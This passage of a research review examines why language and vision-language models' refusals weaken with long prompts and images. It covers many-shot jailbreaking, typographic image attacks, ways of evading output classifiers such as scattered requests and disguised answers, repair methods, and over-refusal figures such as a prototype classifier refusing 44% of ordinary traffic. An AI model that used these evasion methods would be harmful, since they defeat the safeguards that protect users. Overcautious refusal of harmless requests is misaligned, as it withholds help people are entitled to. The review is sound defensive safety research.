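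The team's attention measurements are harder to interpret. At the layers most closely linked to refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text, and harmful parts of pictures received 2.98% of the attention that went to the image. A picture usually has many more tokens than a short question, so each part tends to get a smaller share. For example, if one word in 20 and 3 image patches in 256 were harmful, the words would have received about three times an equal share of attention, and the patches about two and a half times. Without the real counts, the two percentages can't show that the model neglected the picture.

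The comparison also set text requests that the models refused against picture requests that they answered. Because the researchers chose the cases by outcome, the answered requests were almost certain to show a weaker refusal signal. Comparing the answered picture requests with picture requests that the same model refused would have been more informative.

An intervention by Xiao and colleagues provides better evidence. They subtracted the average activation for picture requests that the model did not refuse from the average for text requests that it did, and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed picture requests. At many layers this made refusal more likely, but often for harmless questions about pictures too. At layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma 3 12B, it affected risky requests much more than harmless ones. Both layers come shortly before those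 where adding a refusal direction had the largest effect. The researchers concluded that the vector from the earlier layer helps the model process the risk, while those from later layers simply produce refusals.

They then adjusted the early vector to affect harmless inputs less, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On VLSBench, the adjusted vector cut Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses from 34.1% to 1.5%, though 300 of the training examples came from that benchmark. On HoliSafe, another benchmark, the success rate of attacks that paired harmless text with unsafe pictures fell only from 92.5% to 64.5%. On a third set of requests, SIUO, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model was not just refusing more.

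The method depends on the model already refusing requests for the same harm in text, as the authors acknowledge. Where it works, the model still has the refusals it learned from text, but the picture fails to trigger them. This supports mismatched generalisation over the idea that the model has no way to refuse such requests.

### Whether long prompts and images fail at the same step

With both long prompts and image inputs, the refusal signal is weak by the time the model begins its answer. This similarity means little on its own, because the same is probably true of most requests that a model fulfils, so the earlier steps matter more.

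More than one step seems to fail when a prompt includes pictures. Some of the answers Xiao's team read showed no sign that the model had detected the danger, while others described the dangerous object but still helped with the request. In Wang's experiment, the signal appeared but faded a few layers later.

In many-shot jailbreaking, the final request is usually explicit and the demonstrations are openly harmful, so the model probably detects the harm but doesn't refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found with some shorter jailbreaks. Repeating their measurement at the last token of the request, while increasing the number of demonstrations before it, would test this directly. Chen's plot doesn't test it directly because it covers only the end of the prompt.

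A single harmful passage in a long document may be a different problem. *LongGuard* (2026) tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe. When harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content the models detected fell from 76% to 25%. Detection was 42 points higher when the researchers reached the same length by repeating the harmful passage, so dilution reduced detection more than length did. Chat models may not behave like these classifiers, but if they do, a long document could keep them from recognizing the harm in the first place, whereas a prompt full of harmful demonstrations wouldn't dilute it.

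None of this evidence comes from inside a commercial model. Customers receive text and sometimes a few probabilities, so only the company can read or change the activations. Chen's added refusal made attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeed less often, but that doesn't show whether those models' activations had drifted or how the refusal affected them. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to proprietary models or larger ones. The long-prompt and image studies examined activations only in models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

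## Experiments on repairs: further training, added prompts and classifiers

Developers can try to repair refusals on long prompts and images by training the model further, changing its input, or adding a classifier safeguard, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Further training changes the model's weights but adds no computation to each answer. The other repairs don't change the weights, so a developer can introduce or remove them quickly, but most of them add a little computation to every request.

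Further training, added prompts and classifiers can all cause over-refusal, so a low attack success rate is a good result only if the model still answers harmless requests and works as well as before.

### Training on longer runs of demonstrations

Anthropic's training in 2024 raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needed, but each further demonstration remained as effective as before. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts in which an assistant insulted users or answered harmful questions. These prompts had between 8 and 65 demonstrations, and each ended with a proper response for the model to learn. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, which were meant to preserve the model's conversational skills and in-context learning.

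They combined this training with a simple change to the input. A company that runs a model can delete from a user's text the special markers that chat software puts between the user's words and the assistant's. An attacker then has to imitate the markers with ordinary characters, which may make the invented dialogue less convincing. Half of the many-shot training examples used imitation markers.

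Two judge models then assessed the answers to attacks with 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions. These are the shares of answers they considered appropriate, with a range where they disagreed:

| Test | Before training | After training | Markers deleted, before training | Markers deleted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
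| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

Training almost eliminated the failures, but on harmful questions, deleting the markers worked just as well without training. The researchers suspect this was partly because a small model couldn't make sense of the imitation markers, in which case deleting them would help a more capable model less.

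On three of the four tests, training also flattened the curve that Anthropic had been unable to flatten, so further demonstrations no longer made the bad answers more likely. On the first set of harmful questions they still did, though only about half as quickly as when the researchers deleted the markers without training the model. The researchers estimated that attacks on this set would begin to work again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Meta released Llama 3.1 with a 128,000-token window, so a prompt of that length would fit easily.

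The retraining did little measured harm. Over-refusal fell, and scores on a standard conversation test dropped only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. The model also learned a new task from examples as well as before, but that task involved sequences of digits and so resembled the puzzles in the training data, which means the result may not show whether in-context learning survived more generally. But in long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers more than twice as often as the retrained model's, apparently because of style.

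### Why the training experiments disagree

The amount of training can't explain the difference. The 4,000 examples would have totaled about 33 million tokens even if each had filled an 8,192-token window, while Anthropic's fine-tuning used as many as a billion tokens.

Prompt length is a more likely explanation. Anthropic trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so it tested whether the repair carried over to prompts three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and 65 of insults, and tested on no more than 48. Their model may have learned to resist attacks of the lengths it was trained on and might still fail on longer ones.

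They think it more likely that the imitation markers in their training data taught the model to recognise invented dialogue in general. They write that without examples of these markers, the repair did not generalise beyond the training set. This explanation is plausible, because a model that treats the dialogue as someone else's text should be less likely to continue it. Their main results don't include a model trained without the markers, so readers can't tell how much difference the markers made.

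The two teams also measured the slope differently. Anthropic's formula includes a floor, *K*, below which the negative log-likelihood never falls, while Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales. Suppose the true curve is 8/√*n* + *K*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. If *K* is 0, a straight line fitted from *n* = 1 to *n* = 48 gives the correct exponent of 0.5. If training raises *K* to 8 and changes nothing else, the same fit gives about 0.14. An apparent slowdown in learning from demonstrations could therefore be a higher floor. Either change would make the model safer, but they are different kinds of repair, and Anthropic had seen neither.

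The models were different too. Anthropic had found that larger models learned faster from harmful demonstrations, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be easier to repair than a large commercial one.

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* makes the stronger claim that this neutralised long attacks even with 256 shots. Kim's experiments partly fit this claim. With an ordinary instruction, attacks on the Llama 3.1 models rarely worked with up to 256 harmful exchanges, but with 512 they usually succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version. We would expect this if training had only raised the number of exchanges an attack needs, although a prompt that fills the whole context window may also confuse a model for other reasons.

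Other results fit Meta's claim less well. The "before training" column in the table above is for a model that Meta had already finished training, and 48 demonstrations still made it insult users almost every time. Meta's training may have covered the harms in the company's internal tests better than other harms.

The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different repairs. If length is the main cause, developers need long safety examples, and longer ones whenever the context window grows. *LongSafety* found that they also need such examples for harmful requests about long documents. If imitation markers are the main cause, much shorter examples might be enough. Training on up to 50 demonstrations, with and without the markers, and then testing with 500 would distinguish between these explanations.

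### Refusals lost while a model learns to see

Teaching a language model to use images can weaken its refusals of typed requests, which is a different problem for image safety training to solve. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) used text-only prompts to compare several vision-language models with the language models they were built on. Llama 2's chat model refused every plain harmful instruction in their test, while MiniGPT-v2, which adds a vision encoder and further fine-tuning to that model, failed to refuse 19% of them.

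The same thing happened to Vicuna. On a second set of unsafe prompts, its 7-billion-parameter version failed to refuse 9.5%, while LLaVA-1.5, the vision-language model based on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. LLaVA also answered 91% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with Vicuna's 74%. Training to answer questions about pictures had apparently made the model more willing to answer questions in general.

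Zong and colleagues suspected that harmful material in the image training data had weakened the model's refusals. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, but when the team removed them and retrained the model, it still failed to refuse 22.5% of the unsafe prompts. The flagged examples accounted for about a quarter of the loss of refusals. The classifier probably missed other harmful examples, and fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

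To restore refusals, the team built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 pictures with about 3,000 requests and answers. Each of the 977 harmful pictures came with one request and an answer explaining the harm. Each of the 1,023 harmless pictures came with a safe request for the model to answer and an unsafe one for it to decline. This pairing keeps the model from learning to refuse every request about a certain kind of picture.

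A developer can mix these examples into the original training or train on them afterwards, along with some ordinary examples to prevent over-refusal. Zong and colleagues report that both methods greatly reduced the success of several attacks, in many cases to nearly zero, with little effect on helpfulness. One of their tests used the typographic images from *FigStep*.

VLGuard training doesn't preserve every model's helpfulness. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 stayed as helpful as before, but InternVL2-8B became overcautious and noticeably less helpful. It attributes LLaVA-1.5's retained helpfulness to training examples that matched the model's original data.

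VLGuard's test pictures come from the same collections as its training pictures, so a good score doesn't show how a model handles unfamiliar kinds of harm. And in the tests that pair a harmless picture with an unsafe request, the text reveals the harm. VLSBench removed such clues, and the same LLaVA model responded safely to at most 35% of its items, even after training with images.

### Training on text and testing on images

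Safety examples with pictures are expensive to collect, so researchers have tested whether text alone is enough. According to Balaji and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues found in 2024 that unlearning on text greatly reduced attack success on images across seven datasets. That study covered only one family of models, and Balaji's team extended the test to three families that connect vision and language in different ways.

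All three became much safer. After text-only unlearning, the success rate on images was below 5% when measured by missing refusals and below 0.5% when measured by a safety classifier. This test used the *FigStep* images, which are pictures of written text, rather than harmful pictures such as the bombs described in the paper's introduction.

The repair worked much less well on 90 new typographic images in 11 styles, including role play and requests in several languages. The difference is therefore between familiar and unfamiliar ways of presenting written requests, and doesn't show that the repair works better for scenes than for writing. The team didn't test the same 90 requests as plain text, so the repaired models might have complied with some of them in that form too.

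It is also unclear how often the new images worked. The models gave no standard refusal phrase in 58% to 69% of their answers, but this measure counts gibberish as a success. The classifier, Llama Guard 4, flagged only 16% to 39% of answers as unsafe. Three people who checked a sample without knowing which model had written each answer found that the classifier had missed about half of the unsafe ones, and 74% of those from models after unlearning. The true rate is probably somewhere between these two measures.

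Balaji and colleagues propose an improved method called CrossInf, which restricts the unlearning to the parts of the network that most affect both text and images. After this unlearning, the classifier flagged no unsafe answers to the 90 images. But LLaVA still failed to refuse 47% of the time, and the team chose each model's best setting using the same images it reported results on. With another setting, one model failed to refuse 98% of the requests, and the classifier still flagged none of its answers. Since the classifier misses so many unsafe answers after unlearning, a score of zero is weak evidence of a complete repair.

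The effect of safety training depends on which part of the model developers train. When the team trained on harmful images and then tested typed requests, the training carried over if it changed the language model, but not if it changed only the vision encoder or the connecting layers. This fits the evidence from inside the models that much of the ability to refuse is already in the language model and that pictures often fail to trigger it.

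### Changing what the model reads

If a model can already refuse harmful requests, a developer may be able to make it refuse more reliably by changing the input. For long prompts, Anthropic's warning text and Chen's added refusal both reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking to a few percent without further training.

The equivalent for images is to convert them into text, which *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) proposes as a way to protect vision-language models. The language model then receives the kind of input that its refusal training covered, and developers can use the method without collecting harmful pictures or changing the model's weights.

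Gong's experiments with *FigStep* suggest how much a perfect conversion of images to text could help. Typing out the words from the images stopped the attack completely on one model, but the attack still worked most of the time on another, which was already poor at refusing harmful typed requests.

When a system converts a picture to text, the description may leave out the detail that makes a request dangerous, or one that a harmless user needs, such as the position of a crack in an X-ray. Jia's team also showed that adversarial images can make even commercial models misdescribe a picture. If the description is wrong, the language model will judge the wrong request. Writing a description for every picture also takes time and computing power.

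### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A classifier safeguard can work even when the model's refusal fails. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe two such safeguards for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early experiments, they had found that training a model to refuse known attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to computer code.

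The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain English. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes thousands of requests and answers on both kinds of subject. The developers then translate, reword and disguise these with known jailbreaks, including long-context ones, and fine-tune language models to tell forbidden text from permitted text. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new training data.

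One classifier reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If *s*ₜ is its estimate after token *t*, the score that matters is the highest so far,

score after *T* tokens = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*_T),

because the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold. The user may already have read something harmful by then. In a test of about 10,000 attacks, this happened in 1.17% of cases.

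Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a domain. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too cautious to sell. The result shows only that strong protection was possible with a very high refusal rate.

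A later version was much more practical. It had a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller classifiers, and it covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to less than 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and using 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals was larger for chemistry questions. The human testers had attacked only the prototype, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that this version would resist one.

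Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attack success rate was 16% for a model without refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% after adding the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. On these prompts, refusal training reduced the rate very little, and the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction. The rate was low even for the unprotected model, probably because the testers had distorted many of the questions while trying to disguise them.

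### Why answers are easier to check than prompts

An attacker can put a request in a picture, a book or hundreds of demonstrations, but usually wants a readable answer. A classifier that sees only the answer doesn't have to cope with all these kinds of input. Suppose a model fulfils a share *c* of harmful requests and the output classifier misses a share *m* of the harmful answers. Then

attack success rate = *c* × *m*.

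If *m* is 1% and a new kind of input raises *c* from 2% to 80%, the success rate rises only from 0.02% to 0.8%. That is forty times as high, but the classifier still limits the damage from an unknown gap in refusal training.

Answers are also shorter than prompts. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude's website, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. A harmful passage that makes up a tiny part of a long prompt may account for most of the answer, so an output classifier is less affected by the dilution that *LongGuard* measured.

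Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3, a classifier that covers a wider range of harms, also suggest that checking outputs causes fewer false alarms than checking inputs. In English, checking inputs reduced harmful answers by 76% but increased refusals of harmless requests by 95%. Checking outputs reduced harmful answers by 75% and increased those refusals by only 25%. A model that wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests before would refuse 3.9% with input checks and 2.5% with output checks. Using both reduced harmful answers by 86% but doubled wrongful refusals. Meta notes that prompts are harder to label than answers, for both people and models, which may explain part of the difference.

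This defence seems well suited to many-shot jailbreaking, since the demonstrations can lead the model to comply but have no direct effect on a classifier that never reads them. Sharma and colleagues report that none of the testers' successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. The most successful testers reworded questions until they looked innocent, or elicited very long answers that scored points through their length.

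### Where output checks fail

The formula assumes that *m* stays the same whatever the attacker does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that changed it. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, harmless context, where the input classifier failed to detect it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that only someone who had also read the prompt could understand it.

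Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so a model that complied would also make more mistakes. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation required in two steps. First, they had a classifier that needs less computation screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Then they replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using learned weights, and turns it into a probability of harm. Because the model has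 already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe takes some care, because the label says only whether the whole exchange is harmful. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position *t* in proportion to

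exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens, and *τ* controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. The probe can then treat the paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal.

In the results for the four systems, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

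| System | Computing cost, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

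The clearest result is the reduction in computation, since the final system passes only about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage. It refused one request in 2,000 (0.05%) when Anthropic ran it alongside real traffic in December 2025. The paper compares this with the previous year's 0.38%, but the 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison and is only slightly higher.

The gain in safety is less certain, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and testers would find one or none by chance roughly one time in nine. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through. No one in the testing programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the programme found some for the third, with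 automated tools and a lot of effort.

An exchange classifier has to understand the prompt as well as the answer, so it loses some of the advantage of checking answers alone. In a long prompt, it has to notice a few harmful passages among many harmless ones. The researchers cut off exchanges at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers, so they did not measure performance on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens. A probe may do better on such prompts if the model's activations still represent a request as harmful after its refusal signal has weakened, as Zhao's team found with some shorter jailbreaks. No one has tested this with hundreds of demonstrations.

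There is even less evidence about images. Some testers in the 2025 programme tried requests written in pictures, but neither paper's main results give a separate success rate for them. An output classifier should catch detailed weapons instructions whether the request came as text or as a photograph, but if it isn't given the picture, it can't catch an answer that is dangerous only because of what the picture shows. In the example of the freezing person and the fire, "in the middle, where it's warmest" looks harmless without the picture.

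## What developers and outside testers report about deployed systems

Companies combine several of these repairs in the products they sell. Much of what is publicly known about how well the combinations work comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The cards cover commercial models whose weights are secret, but each company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

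### OpenAI's tests before it released image input

Before most customers could send images to GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether images could bypass the refusals the model had learned from text. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes two such tests. In one, the team turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. In the other, it took harmful requests from GPT-4's earlier tests and replaced up to two words in each with images that had the same meaning, so the model had to combine the text with the images.

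The team also trained the model on requests that combine text and pictures. They used GPT-4 to find the most harmful phrases in existing text examples, replaced those phrases with pictures from the web, and had reviewers remove poor substitutions. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. If the test requests were made the same way as the training requests, this score is weaker evidence that the model would refuse requests with other kinds of pictures.

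OpenAI added a check outside the model for text inside images. Software extracted the text, and the company's moderation system scored it, as it already did with typed text. The trained model and the company's refusal system together met the target of refusing 100% of screenshots of harmful requests. A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent tests about one time in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a system never fails.

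Adding image input apparently did not weaken GPT-4's refusals of typed requests, which OpenAI found to be as reliable as before. Zong and colleagues found that refusals did weaken in small open models. The order of training may explain the difference. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4V on text and images together, then trained it to refuse harmful requests. LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 started as language models that already refused harmful requests and were then fine-tuned on images.

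Outside experts who probed GPT-4V for weaknesses before its release found some that resemble those in later experiments with scenes. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it might not refuse when given a lesser-known name or a symbol. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when given their picture without their name. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases but not all.

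The card doesn't describe any test of images altered pixel by pixel, so it provides no figures to support Qi's report that OpenAI had privately confirmed similar threats. It cites the 2023 version of Qi's study, but in a passage about a different attack, in which written instructions or visual clues are put into a picture.

OpenAI's caution also limited what harmless users could do with GPT-4V. Be My Eyes, a company that makes tools for visually impaired people, had been testing the model with blind users since March 2023, and by September, 16,000 of them were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what the people in their photos looked like. But OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to identify people or guess traits such as their age and race, and it refused to identify them more than 98% of the time. OpenAI was still working on a way to describe faces to blind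 users without naming anyone.

### Why Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking

Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing its attack in April 2024. It had found the attack hard to stop and hoped other researchers would help find a defence. It had already told academics and competitors in confidence, and wanted developers to routinely share such discoveries. The attack was so simple, and so close to earlier work on short prompts, that somebody else would probably have found it soon. Anthropic also did not think the models of the time posed truly catastrophic risks, so it wanted to start on the problem before stronger models arrived.

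Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* compares this kind of sharing to the way firms and researchers disclose software flaws. The comparison is imperfect because someone who finds a software flaw normally gives the maker time to fix it before telling the public. Anthropic had no complete fix for many-shot jailbreaking to wait for, since further training had only delayed the attack.

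The simplicity of the attack is the most convincing of the four reasons, because keeping it secret achieves little if others are likely to discover it too. There is also some evidence that publication helped. Meta trained Llama 3 against long runs of demonstrations the same year, and researchers outside Anthropic later tested several fixes. Meta might have done that training anyway after a private warning.

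Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk has weakened over time. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, the company treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. If someone found an equally simple attack on such a model, the case for keeping the details private until the developer had a defence would be stronger.

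### Long conversations with ordinary users

Many-shot jailbreaking in its basic form requires a programming interface, but anyone can have a long conversation with a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation with ChatGPT grew longer. It published the statement on the day the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. As an example, OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts but, many messages later, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

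A conversation like this is very different from a constructed attack because the model writes its own replies. Under the Bayesian argument, an early refusal makes later refusals more likely, but one bad answer could also make the next more likely.

The user may also not be trying to get around the safeguards. Someone in distress might reveal it gradually, without any single alarming message, and may need support more than a refusal. A filter that looks for invented dialogues would not help this person. The model has to detect how the conversation has changed and still respond properly after hundreds of messages.

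OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can go in different directions. OpenAI checks every message from the model, and the score is the share that complies with its policies. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects.

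An average score over all messages can hide the weakening of safeguards in long conversations that OpenAI described in 2025. If a model writes 50 messages in a conversation and each independently has a 98% chance of being safe, only about 36% of such conversations would contain no unsafe message. A model that is safe in all of its first 40 messages but in only nine of its last ten would also score 98%. A developer would have to report separate scores for early and late messages to show whether safeguards still weaken with length.

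OpenAI has changed the product as well as the model, adding a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. It tested Astra with and without this safeguard on conversations in which harmful intent becomes clear only from the context. Fu's experiment posed a similar problem, and models often failed to refuse an aim that they had to infer from scattered pieces. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take a break during long sessions, which may help them but doesn't make the model's refusals more reliable.

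### GPT-6 Astra's image and jailbreak tests

OpenAI tested Astra with forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, and measured the share of responses that were safe. It first used these tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower on hateful content, but OpenAI reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

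Older models had already come close to the maximum on what appear to be the same tests. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists these shares of safe responses:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| Extremism | 96.4% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| Illicit content | 94.6% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
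| Attack planning | 95.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Erotic content | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

GPT-4o looked far less safe on VLSBench, where the typed questions give no sign of harm, than on OpenAI's own tests. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and VLSBench includes accidental hazards that OpenAI's tests may not cover. But if the text in OpenAI's test requests reveals the harm, the high scores may mostly reflect refusals triggered by the text.

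In Astra's first jailbreak test, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that language models had written to jailbreak its earlier models. Astra refused a high share of them, and two of those earlier models refused fewer. The choice of prompts favors Astra in this comparison, and OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores are expected for this reason.

This kind of selection can also make a new model look like a bigger improvement than it is. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on its own random 5% of prompts. If the test consists only of prompts on which the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 95%. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker model that was not used to generate Astra's training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise the attacks, but doesn't remove a new model's advantage on prompts written for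 old ones.

A second test is closer to what a determined person would do. The attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns, and Astra gets credit only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt. Under this rule, a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would get credit only about 37% of the time if it faced 100 of them. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones OpenAI had used to train it.

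OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the card, also claims that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "across longer trajectories", meaning longer series of messages and actions in a conversation or task. The overview gives no figures for this claim, or for images or long prompts. A model that resists jailbreaks over many turns may still fail when someone puts hundreds of demonstrations, with answers the model didn't write, into one prompt.

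### Testing the model or testing the product

OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's protection as a combination of trained refusals, classifiers, and detection of abuse after it has happened. Testing the model alone is a good way to find out whether its refusals have improved. By contrast, GPT-4V's 100% score came from the model and the refusal system together, so it doesn't show how many screenshots the model would have refused on its own.

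Users encounter all of a product's safeguards together, and these can differ between products. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety guidance, than through the API without a system prompt, both in single requests and in longer conversations. An outside researcher who tests only the API could therefore underestimate how safe claude.ai is.

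According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks meant for Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A refusal may therefore result from Opus 5.5's training, a classifier's decision or Opus 4.8's training, and only Anthropic can easily find out which.

With Opus 5.5, Anthropic also prevents newer API customers from editing Claude's earlier context. It introduced this restriction to make the model's abilities harder for others to copy. Any protection against the invented dialogues used in many-shot jailbreaking would be a side benefit and would need to be measured.

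### Mixed results for Claude and Gemini

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was safer than its predecessor, Opus 5, in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons but less safe in those about surveillance and influence operations. It also gave a slightly lower share of harmless responses to single harmful requests, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. The summary in Anthropic's system card gives no figures for these changes, so readers can't tell from it whether they are large enough to matter.

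The results also varied by task. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests in the standard tests. When it worked as an agent without production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A more helpful agent may rely more on classifiers to stop misuse. Anthropic says it has temporarily set its cybersecurity safeguards to block more than it would like while it tries to reduce false alarms.

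Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of these cybersecurity safeguards. This is reassuring only to the extent that its testers tried hard enough and that less severe jailbreaks do little harm. It is also weak evidence about other subjects, since a company may use classifiers to block cybersecurity and weapons misuse but rely mostly on the model's refusals to prevent ordinary fraud.

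*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum critique of an earlier Anthropic card, argues that Anthropic's multi-turn tests, which used synthetic conversations and outside testers who adapted their attacks, may not cover the way real jailbreaks develop. The objection is reasonable, though it applies to any test in which a program plays the user, including OpenAI's. Simulations let a developer run thousands of long conversations, but real users are more varied, and some will keep trying for weeks.

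Google reports image safety separately from text safety, but only as a change from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's February 2026 *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro of −0.33% for requests with images and +0.10% for text. Google describes the text result as "non-egregious", which suggests that the numbers measure violations. If so, Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly safer than Gemini 3.0 Pro with images and slightly less safe with text.

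A change of this size means little without a starting rate. If the fall of 0.33 is in percentage points, it could take the violation rate from 10% to 9.67%, leaving the model about as unsafe as before, or from 0.40% to 0.07%, eliminating more than four fifths of the failures.

### Why the scores do not form a series

GPT-4V's 97.2% from 2023 is hard to compare with a current model's score because developers keep changing their tests. OpenAI introduced harder tests because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the old ones, and it warns readers not to compare most scores across system cards. It retests earlier models for each new card, sometimes using a later version than the one it first released. Anthropic also updated its multi-turn tests on surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of misuse.

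These changes are mostly sensible, because a test that every model passes can't show whether the next model is safer, and old jailbreaks are a poor guide to new ones. But they mean that a card usually supports only the claim that a model did better or worse than its predecessor on the current test. If each new test is harder than the last, scores can fall from one year to the next even as models become safer.

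Companies also revise their cards after publication. OpenAI changed the Astra card several times in its first month, once to correct health scores after finding a mistake in its test setup. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's documents, lists its card for Gemini 4 Argon as updated on 13 October 2026, about two weeks after Google announced the model. Because scores can change, anyone who quotes one should note the date.

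### Outside testers and contests

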